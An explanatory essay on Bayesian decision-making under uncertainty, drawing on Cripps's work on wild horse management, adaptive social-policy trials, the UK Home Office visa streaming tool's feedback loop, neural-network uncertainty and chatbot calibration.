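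The April results also show why forecasters need more than calibration. Their intervals need to be as narrow as possible while still containing the true count as often as stated. An interval from zero to a million deaths would contain nearly every count, but it would not help anyone decide how many ventilators to order.

### Horses without a model

Unlike the COVID-19 researchers, who had rival models and daily data, the government had no good model and little data when it had to decide how many wild horses Kosciuszko National Park in New South Wales should hold. The community had been divided over the horses for more than half a century. Some people value them as heritage, and others want to protect the alpine environment from them.

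Cripps and Durrant-Whyte describe uncertainty about both the number of horses in the park and the damage they do. In the 2020 survey, observers counted horses from a helicopter along selected strips of land. The survey gave a range of 9,000 to 22,000 horses, with 14,000 as the quoted figure. No established model links the number of horses to the damage. Deer and other invasive species also damage the park, and comparisons between fenced and unfenced areas give only small samples.

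The management plan, which one of the two authors helped develop, started from the broadly agreed point that about 350 horses can find homes outside the park each year. A herd of about 3,000 grows by roughly that number annually, or about 12%, so rehoming alone could keep it stable. At that rate, 9,000 horses would add about 1,050 a year and 22,000 would add about 2,570. Rehoming could not keep up in either case, so a better count would not change that conclusion. It would change how many horses must be removed to reach 3,000, which ranges from 6,000 to 19,000.

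The figure of 3,000 is based on how many horses can be rehomed and doesn't account for how many the park can tolerate. It also depends on the growth rate. If the herd grew by 18% a year, rehoming could hold a herd of only about 1,900 steady.

The proposed cycle was meant to fill these gaps. Drones would count the horses continuously, and the public would see the count in real time. Deep-learning software would measure damage in drone images. With better estimates of the horse population and the damage, managers would choose which further information to collect and revise the number of horses. The 2022 paper describes this as a plan and gives no results.

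### Choosing the next observation

For the choice of what to measure next, Cripps and Durrant-Whyte propose a rule from information theory. Suppose a geologist can take one more sample at any of several locations l, and the result x_l will be either sandstone or granite. Given existing data y, the rule chooses the location with the largest expected information gain about the unknown θ:

gain(l) = Σ_j ∫ [log p(θ | y, x_l = j) − log p(θ | y)] × P(x_l = j | θ) × p(θ | y) dθ

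The bracket is the change in the log-probability of θ after result j. The rest of the formula averages that change over every possible result and every value of θ, weighted by how probable they are. This average equals the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In the drilling problem from the Cripps lecture, the chance of granite before the core sample is 2% and the entropy is 0.098 nats. A negative result cuts the chance to 0.1% and the entropy to 0.008. A positive result raises the chance to 24.4% and the entropy to 0.556, so the company becomes less certain than before. Averaging over the two results gives

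(0.078 × 0.556) + (0.922 × 0.008) ≈ 0.051 nats

The sample therefore removes about 0.047 of the 0.098 nats, nearly half of the uncertainty. But it costs nearly twice what it is worth to the company, so it is still a bad purchase. If a successful well brought in only $400 million, the sample would be worth nothing, even though the information gain would be the same. Information gain can rank possible samples by how much uncertainty they remove, but a decision-maker needs expected utility to judge whether any of them is worth its price.

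### Does the rule work where knowledge runs out?

The rule needs a distribution for θ and the chance of each result for each value of θ. For granite, physics and earlier surveys supply both. For the horses, working out the chance of each result would require a model of how horses damage the park, which nobody has. Cripps says in the lecture that probability cannot represent knowledge uncertainty, so a probability calculation is an odd remedy to offer. The 2022 paper makes the more cautious claim that such problems need new approaches to Bayesian inference.

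The best reply is the paper's advice to start with what is known, "however trivial it may be", and to gather data in stages before applying the formula. There is a workable statistical model for counting horses, though not for the damage they do. Data from fenced plots can then support a rough model of damage in one kind of terrain. Each step turns some of the knowledge uncertainty into parameter or model uncertainty, to which the formula applies. This seems to me an accurate description of how science often proceeds, but it means that people must rely on their own judgement for the earliest and perhaps most important choices about what to measure.

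The formula can also mislead researchers later on, because it values an observation by how much it would reveal about the models already on the list. Suppose every model on the list attributes deer damage to horses. Researchers following the formula might then use the drones to count horses more precisely, when a fence that keeps out horses but admits deer would expose the mistake. A follower of Savage could add a model called "something else" and give it a prior probability, but no observation could update that probability unless the model also had a likelihood. One safeguard is to spend part of the budget on observations chosen without using the current models, such as surveys of randomly chosen plots.

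Revising a decision as evidence arrives also works best when mistakes are easy to undo. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte say that decisions in both of their examples are hard to reverse. A manager can adjust next year's target for the herd, but may not be able to restore a damaged stream bank. Waiting for a better model also has a drawback, because the horses keep breeding.

### Trials that change as they run

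Social policy gives researchers a chance that the lockdowns did not, because a government can often try a programme on some people before extending it to everyone. Cripps, Lopatnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Adaptive Trials for Social Policy*, propose trials in which each round of results helps to decide what happens in the next. The organisers start with a prior for the programme's effect θ, choose an action a, such as a number of tutoring hours, and observe an outcome y. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next round. At each round they choose the action with the highest expected utility:

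U(a) = ∫∫ u(a, y, θ) × p(y | θ, a) × p(θ | data so far) dy dθ

This is the drilling calculation, except that it also averages over results that have not come in yet. The utility u can include what researchers would learn from the trial as well as how much it would help the participants. The calculation extends only one round ahead, which keeps it manageable but can miss a better sequence of actions.

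The team illustrates the method with simulated data on tutoring. The true benefit follows an S-shaped curve centred on six hours a month, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The prior assumes a fairly smooth curve but does not assume that more tutoring is always better. A fixed trial takes 12 measurements, evenly spaced from 0 to 12 hours. The adaptive trial picks its first point at random, then repeatedly chooses the number of hours with the highest score:

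score = estimated benefit + 30 × estimated slope + 10 × uncertainty about the benefit

The last term favors measurements where little is known, and the slope term favors them where an extra hour seems to help most. After six measurements, the adaptive trial had less uncertainty than the fixed trial had after 12, and its estimate near six hours was closer to the true curve.

The saving is real in this example, but the example favours the adaptive trial because its score directs it towards the steep part of the curve, which is also where the trials are compared. A school would have little reason to stop at the steepest point, since the next hour would help almost as much as the last. On a standard S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1 around six hours, the average benefit per hour is highest at about eight. The adaptive trial also has to wait for each result before choosing the next action. If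 each measurement took a school term, 12 rounds would take three years in Australia, while the fixed trial could run all 12 at once. Testing several options in each round would reduce the delay but lose some of the efficiency.

The team's strongest argument against conventional randomised trials is about how their results are used. Suppose a government will fund tutoring nationally if it raises results by at least 10%, and a pilot finds an average rise of 10% with a 95% interval from 7% to 13%. A conventional test would not establish that the true effect is at least 10%, and the government may drop the programme. A Bayesian would report roughly a 50% chance that it is, and the government could weigh that against the cost. However, this advantage does not require an adaptive trial, because anyone can do the same Bayesian calculation with the results of a fixed one.

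### Whose prior, and who gets the help?

Critics object that priors are subjective. Cripps and colleagues answer that the organisers have to state a prior openly and defend it, and that others can check how much it affects the results. An organisation can consult teachers or the community when choosing a prior, or choose one that assumes very little. People with different priors and values can also reanalyse the same results.

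That answer works well for the analysis but is less complete for the trial, because one prior and one utility determine who gets which programme while it is running. A sceptic can reanalyse the results later with another prior, but may find few observations of the option that looked unpromising under the first prior.

The team's argument about fairness concerns the control group in a conventional trial, who go without a service that may well help them. Researchers often justify this by saying they do not know whether the service works, but the team argues that not knowing the outcome is different from thinking all outcomes equally likely. If in-person tutoring begins to look better for children under 12, an adaptive trial can give more of them in-person tutors while it continues. The weights in the utility set the balance between helping the trial's participants and learning what would help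 later children.

But early results can mislead, and the children who join first bear more of that risk. If a trial shares information between groups, as the rainfall model did between sites, there is also a risk to small groups, because their estimates may move too far towards what works for the majority. The organisers can require a minimum number of participants from each group, or keep some random assignment throughout, but both protections make them slower to act on the results.

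In *Learning while doing* (July 2025), Cripps, Gales and Lopatnikova proposed a broader version of the idea to Australian policymakers, which they call Bayesian Adaptive Learning. A department would state its current beliefs, test them with a targeted programme, update them using the data it collects, and test again. They say this would complement randomised trials and would not suit every problem. They expect resistance from governments that want certainty before they act, and say departments would need new skills and systems.

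Their main example is school completion, since nearly one in five Australian students do not successfully complete Years 10 to 12. They report that a Bayesian analysis of a long-running survey found a sense of belonging at ages 12 to 13 to be a stronger driver of academic success and lower absenteeism than attendance programmes alone. The survey followed children without assigning them to any intervention, so something else may have affected both belonging and success, which is the same kind of problem as with the lockdown estimates. They add that the evidence on how to increase belonging is inconsistent, which makes the question well suited to an adaptive trial.

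Medical researchers already use Bayesian adaptive trials, and adaptive trials of several treatments at once were important in the response to COVID-19. For social policy, Cripps and co-authors have so far offered the simulated tutoring example and the 2025 proposal, neither of which reports results from a real trial.

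## Why does Cripps say automated decisions must carry uncertainty, and is that right?

Many automated systems act on a single best guess, rather than on probabilities as an adaptive trial does. In the *Uncertainty* lecture, Cripps calls it irresponsible AI to treat a model's outputs as observations and ignore the inherent, parameter and model uncertainty in them. As in the drilling problem, nearly every decision that an AI system makes or supports depends on something nobody knows for certain. Expected utility averages over that unknown, so a system that discards its uncertainty can't calculate which action is best.

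### A drone and a visa system

One of the lecture's examples is a drone that searches a city for pollution hotspots. Its software keeps an estimate of the pollution at each place and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. One rule for choosing the next destination, called the upper confidence bound, picks the place with the highest

score = estimated pollution + k × uncertainty

where k controls how much the drone explores. Suppose one street has an estimate of 50 with a standard deviation of 2, and another has an estimate of 40 with a standard deviation of 10. With k = 2 the scores are 54 and 60, so the drone flies to the second street. With k = 0 it would go back to the first, and might never discover that the second was worse. In the lecture's demonstration, a drone using this rule kept returning to two heavily polluted areas, while one that flew at random mapped the city poorly.

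Every flight brings back a real reading, but the system in Cripps's example of failure, the "UK visa fiasco", took in its own output. As Cripps tells it, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a model to sort visa applicants into low, medium and high risk, partly from their past immigration breaches. In later rounds, the Home Office entered the model's earlier predictions of high risk as if they were recorded breaches. The real model was not public, so Cripps uses a standard regression in its place. The figures come from a broadcaster's illustration with two invented countries, each with 100 applicants in 2015.

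| | Red country | Blue country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past breaches | 33% | 26% | 7 points |
| Predicted high risk, 2015 | 34% | 23% | 11 points |
| Refused a visa, 2017 | 43% | 20% | 23 points |

The evidence of a difference was weak from the start. If the breach rates come from those 100 applicants from each country, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 20 percentage points. The later rounds added no information about either country, yet the gap more than tripled.

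A correct Bayesian update would not have moved. If a program computes a prediction ŷ from old data D, then anyone who has D already has everything in ŷ that bears on the unknown θ:

p(θ | D, ŷ) = p(θ | D)

Treating ŷ as new data breaks this rule, and the damage depends on how the system does it. Suppose in each round it flags 33 of 100 red applicants and records them as breaches. The estimated rate stays at 33%, but the uncertainty shrinks. With a flat prior, the original 100 records give a 95% interval of about 25% to 43%. After nine rounds the system has 1,000 records, 900 of them predictions, and the interval narrows to 30% to 36%, although nobody has observed another applicant.

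The gap widens only if something also exaggerates the difference, and yes-or-no labels can do that. If the system uses only an applicant's country and labels anyone with more than a 30% chance of a breach as high risk, it flags every red applicant and no blue ones in a single round. Other information about the applicants would weaken this effect. Cripps says the loop in the illustration would eventually refuse practically everyone from the red country. This result depends on the illustration's model, and other feedback loops would settle at a lower rate. Keeping the 33% probability instead of replacing it with a label would prevent the exaggeration, so Cripps's remedy works in this example.

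### What the Home Office tool did

The real system worked differently. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, a 2017 report by the official inspectorate for borders and immigration (ICIBI), describes a "streaming tool" that the Home Office had been introducing since 2015. The tool used yes-or-no questions to rate each application green, amber or red, and officials then decided whether to grant the visa. The inspectors obtained figures for visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017.

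| Rating | Applications | Refused | Daily target per official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 decisions |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 decisions |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 decisions |

Officials therefore granted nearly half of the red applications, whereas in Cripps's account a high-risk prediction meant no visa. But the rating probably influenced officials' decisions. An official who wanted to approve a red application had to justify it to a more senior one, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Managers did not have to review decisions that agreed with the rating. When the inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating to defend them. The refusal rates cannot show how much of the difference came from this influence and how much from weaker applications. For settlement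 visas at the same office, officials approved more of the red applications (72%) than of the amber ones (62.5%).

The ratings also hid the difference between parameter uncertainty and inherent uncertainty. Amber covered both applicants about whom officials knew almost nothing (parameter uncertainty) and applicants whose long records contained evenly balanced evidence (inherent uncertainty). Further checks could help a great deal with the first group but much less with the second.

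According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities whose applications automatically got a red rating. It could add a nationality that had a high number of "adverse events", which included refused visa applications as well as overstaying and unauthorised work. This created a feedback loop, because a red rating made refusal more likely and each refusal helped to keep the nationality on the list.

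So the Home Office fed back officials' decisions, not the tool's predictions. This makes the statistical problem harder than the one in the lecture. A refusal records what an official did, but nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have broken the rules. A Bayesian model could allow for this by making the chance of refusal depend on the rating as well as on the applicant's risk. If officials refused red applications at much the same rate whatever the risk, refusing one would be almost no evidence of risk. But somebody has to know about the feedback loop and include it in the model. Adding error bars to the existing ratings would not have removed the loop.

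Statistical uncertainty was not the main issue in the legal dispute either. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove argued that the tool was discriminatory and its feedback loop irrational. The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court ruled, but denied that it discriminated. BBC News' *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* quotes the department as saying it was redesigning its processes to be "more streamlined and secure".

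The replacement initially ignored nationality. Staff checked four criteria by hand, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023): recent travel, the cost of the trip relative to income, two years of employment, and a planned stay of under a month. If an applicant met at least three, the application went to a junior official as a "non-complex" case. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, as part of a revised routing process.

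Refusals still feed into the current system, though more narrowly. ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers*, carried out between March and October 2025, found that the system's risk profiles rely mainly on asylum claims by people who had been given visas and on refusals for deception, such as false documents. A refusal for a forged bank statement is better evidence than a refusal in general, but officials will find more forgeries in the groups they check more closely. The profiles leave out overstaying itself, because the Home Office's records of who has left the country are unreliable.

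### Bias survives honest error bars

If the original records are biased, propagating uncertainty carries the bias forward. Suppose 20% of visitors from each of two countries overstay, but immigration officers catch 60% of overstayers from the first country and only 30% from the second. The records then show overstay rates of 12% and 6%. With 10,000 visitors from each country, the 95% intervals extend less than a percentage point either side of those figures. A model that treats the records as accurate will therefore give a probability close to 1 that visitors from the first country are more likely to overstay, at about twice the rate, and that error will carry into any later calculation that uses its output.

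A better model includes the detection rate d:

recorded rate = true rate × d

The records alone determine only the product. If an analyst knows only that d lies between 25% and 75% in each country, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 48% in the first and from 8% to 24% in the second. Both ranges include the correct rate of 20%. The model's ranges now reflect what the records can support, because the analyst asked how officers collected them. Narrowing the ranges would require different data, such as reliable exit records or checks on randomly chosen visitors.

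Cripps also says that synthetic data, which a model generates, can be useful but contain only the information in the model, so researchers must tie them to real observations. In the Cooper Basin work, researchers did this by comparing simulated geology with instrument readings. Real observations may also be biased, so they need checking too. The Royal Statistical Society, in *AI is Statistics* (2026), warns that simulations based on biased data will never reproduce the views of people the data represent poorly.

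A posterior also cannot determine whether a government should judge applicants by nationality at all. Even if the records were perfect and applicants from one country really did break the rules more often, most applicants from that country might still obey them. British equality law restricts the use of nationality but allows exceptions that ministers authorise. In a Bayesian decision, such a restriction belongs in the set of permitted actions or in the utility function, and better calibration does not replace it.

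### When uncertainty matters most

Cripps asks for more care with some decisions than with others, and the lecture ends with two scenarios that show the difference. In the first, which includes supermarket pricing and online advertising, the user only wants a prediction, data are plentiful, mistakes are brief and reversible, and the people who built the system bear the consequences. Ignoring uncertainty there leads to worse decisions but probably not to a catastrophe. In the second, the user needs to understand causes, data are sparse, decisions are hard to reverse and have long-term effects, and the people whom the system judges bear the consequences. Cripps puts visas, government interventions, drilling and the wild horses in this group, and says that ignoring uncertainty in such cases is irresponsible.

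These conditions do not always occur together. A drilling company pays for its own dry wells. Britain received more than 2.75 million visit visa applications in the year to June 2025, so it has plenty of data about applicants, but its data on which visitors overstay are poor. The most useful condition may be who bears the consequences of a mistake, because that affects whether anyone finds out about it. A shop that sets a bad price soon sees its sales fall, but a ministry that wrongly refuses a tourist may never find out, and has less reason to check because the tourist bears the consequences.

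For a single yes-or-no decision about one applicant, expected utility depends only on the averaged probability. If an applicant has a 30% chance of overstaying, the official should act the same way whether that figure is a precisely known rate or the average of a vague posterior, unless the official can gather more evidence first. This limits Cripps's claim. Although the system must average over its uncertainty, an error bar on the probability may not change the decision in such cases.

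Uncertainty about the overstay rate can matter a great deal when a decision covers many applicants. If 1,000 applicants each have a known 30% risk of overstaying, probably between about 270 and 330 will overstay. If their shared rate could be anything from 10% to 50%, the number could be between about 100 and 500. The range is wider because an error about the shared rate affects everyone in the group, while errors about individuals largely cancel out. A government making a rule for a whole nationality therefore needs the full posterior, even if an official handling one case does not.

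### Neural networks

These calculations assume that a model can produce a sensible posterior, which is difficult for neural networks. Cripps explains why by replacing the cafe's straight line with a small network, which passes temperature through layers of simple calculations to predict sales. Unlike the slope of the line, none of the network's 105 weights has a plain meaning on its own. A prior on the weights mainly stops the fitted curve from being too wiggly, and it is hard to tell what that prior implies about uncertainty. Cripps gives ChatGPT, with 175 billion parameters, as the extreme case.

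A prior on a network's weights can make sense even if the individual weights have no meaning. The cosine waves in the rainfall model have no separate meaning either, but the prior on them makes sense because it describes how smooth the whole spectrum should be. A researcher can judge a network's prior in the same way, by drawing weights from it and looking at the resulting curves. This is practical for a model of drink sales but much harder for one that writes essays, since nobody can plot its behaviour as a curve.

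Cripps's other concern is that many settings of the weights fit equally well, so an analyst who explores only one group of settings will understate the uncertainty. Missing some of these settings is harmless. If a network has one layer of ten units of a common type, an analyst can reorder the units, or reverse the signs of all the weights into and out of any unit, without changing the output. This gives 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, settings with identical predictions, so missing all but one of them does not affect the forecast.

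Problems arise when settings that agree on the existing data disagree elsewhere. Two networks might fit the cafe's sales equally well between 15 and 30 degrees, but one might predict that sales will rise further at 40 degrees and the other that they will collapse as customers stay at home. The owner would have to compare the two to learn that the records cannot support a forecast for such a hot day. Cripps accepts that neural networks are very useful for prediction, and describes measuring their uncertainty as an active area of research.

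Supporters of Bayesian deep learning want to build that uncertainty in. In *Building Reliable AI*, a Helmholtz Munich interview, the machine-learning researcher Vincent Fortuin explains that treating a network's parameters as random variables produces a range of possible predictions instead of one. A medical system could then recognise an unusual patient and leave the decision to a doctor. The interview gives no test results for such systems. Fortuin and 24 other researchers made the general case for Bayesian deep learning in a position paper, which also lists open problems.

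### Cheaper ways to measure doubt

A serious objection to doing this fully for large models is the amount of computing and storage it would need. Sampling was slow even for the Cooper Basin model, which had only 101 unknowns. One copy of a model with 175 billion parameters takes up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 posterior samples would take up 35 terabytes, and each question would need 100 runs. Researchers can reduce these demands by treating only some of the weights as uncertain, but the result then leaves out uncertainty about the rest. By Cripps's own rule about the value of information, the extra computing is worthwhile only if it could improve decisions by more than it costs.

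An ensemble is a simpler option. Researchers train several networks from different random starting points and see how far their answers differ. The networks may end up with quite different weights, so comparing them can reveal differences that a search around one setting would miss. But they usually share training data, so they can all make the same mistake. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less compute, runs one network repeatedly with randomly chosen parts switched off.

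Conformal prediction needs no prior and works with any model. The cafe could set aside 99 days of records that played no part in fitting its model, and list the size of the forecast error on each. For 95% coverage, it takes the error ranked 95th from the smallest. If that is 40 drinks, a forecast of 200 becomes an interval from 160 to 240. In general, with n days set aside and a permitted error rate α, the rule is

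interval = forecast ± the error ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, even if the model is poor, although a poor model will give a wide interval. The guarantee requires the new day to be exchangeable with the days set aside, which roughly means that it could have been any one of them. A heatwave or a new competitor would break that condition.

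The guarantee also applies only to coverage averaged over all applicants. If 90% of applicants belong to a large group with 97% coverage and the other 10% to a small group with 77%, overall coverage is exactly 95%. Analysts can calibrate each group separately if they have enough cases. A more basic problem for visas is that the method needs true outcomes, and the Home Office can never observe how refused applicants would have behaved. Intervals based only on the people it admitted may not have the stated coverage for those it refused.

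These alternatives weaken the lecture's closing suggestion that Bayes' rule is the one equation for the job, because an engineer can account for uncertainty without a prior. But to weigh unsold stock against lost sales, the cafe needs the probability of selling more than 220 drinks. A conformal interval of 160 to 240 doesn't provide that probability, while the Bayesian approach does, subject to its assumptions.

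### Chatbots that guess

In March 2026 the Royal Statistical Society wrote that most tools based on large models had "no natural way to express uncertainty" or to signal that a question was beyond their abilities. Language models do calculate probabilities, but these measure how likely the next piece of text is, not whether a claim is true. A model might split the probability of a correct answer among five wordings, or give a high probability to a common mistake.

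Users can ask a chatbot to state its confidence, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Either number is useful only if it is calibrated, which testers can check on questions with known answers. Those questions must resemble the intended use, since calibration on general-knowledge questions may not hold for visa law.

A model also needs a reason to admit ignorance. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points and a blank is worth zero. Developers who train or select models by such scores therefore reward guessing. If each wrong answer costs c points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance p of being right satisfies

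p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of one point the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of four it is 80%. This is the same as the drilling company's break-even calculation. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still guess too often if its developers set the penalty too low.

The society's recommendations are close to Cripps's position. It wants British government guidance to require departments to quantify and communicate the uncertainty in AI outputs, and regulators to require results for subgroups. It also asks for evidence of how high-stakes systems perform when new cases differ from the training data, which an error bar based on the training data may not show.

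### Doubts that do not fit a number

Some uncertainty in professional work cannot be measured. The title of *Beyond quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), an article on professional AI systems that Fortuin co-wrote, reflects this concern. A visa official may wonder whether an applicant's unusual family arrangement counts as a reason to return home. That partly depends on what the rule means, which more data on overstaying would not settle. A figure such as "70% eligible" could make an open question of interpretation look like a measured risk.

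Cripps has a partial answer, because she has already said that probability cannot represent knowledge uncertainty. On that view, an automated system should sometimes express doubt in words or refer the case to a person, without attaching a number. But then the claim that AI must quantify its uncertainty needs an exception for some of the hardest cases, and somebody has to decide which cases those are.

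Referring a case to a person also works only if that person has time to think about it. At Croydon's target of 75 green applications a day, an official had about six minutes for each. Agencies must also be willing to check automated decisions, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) urges, following a complaint about protection and bridging visas in Australia.
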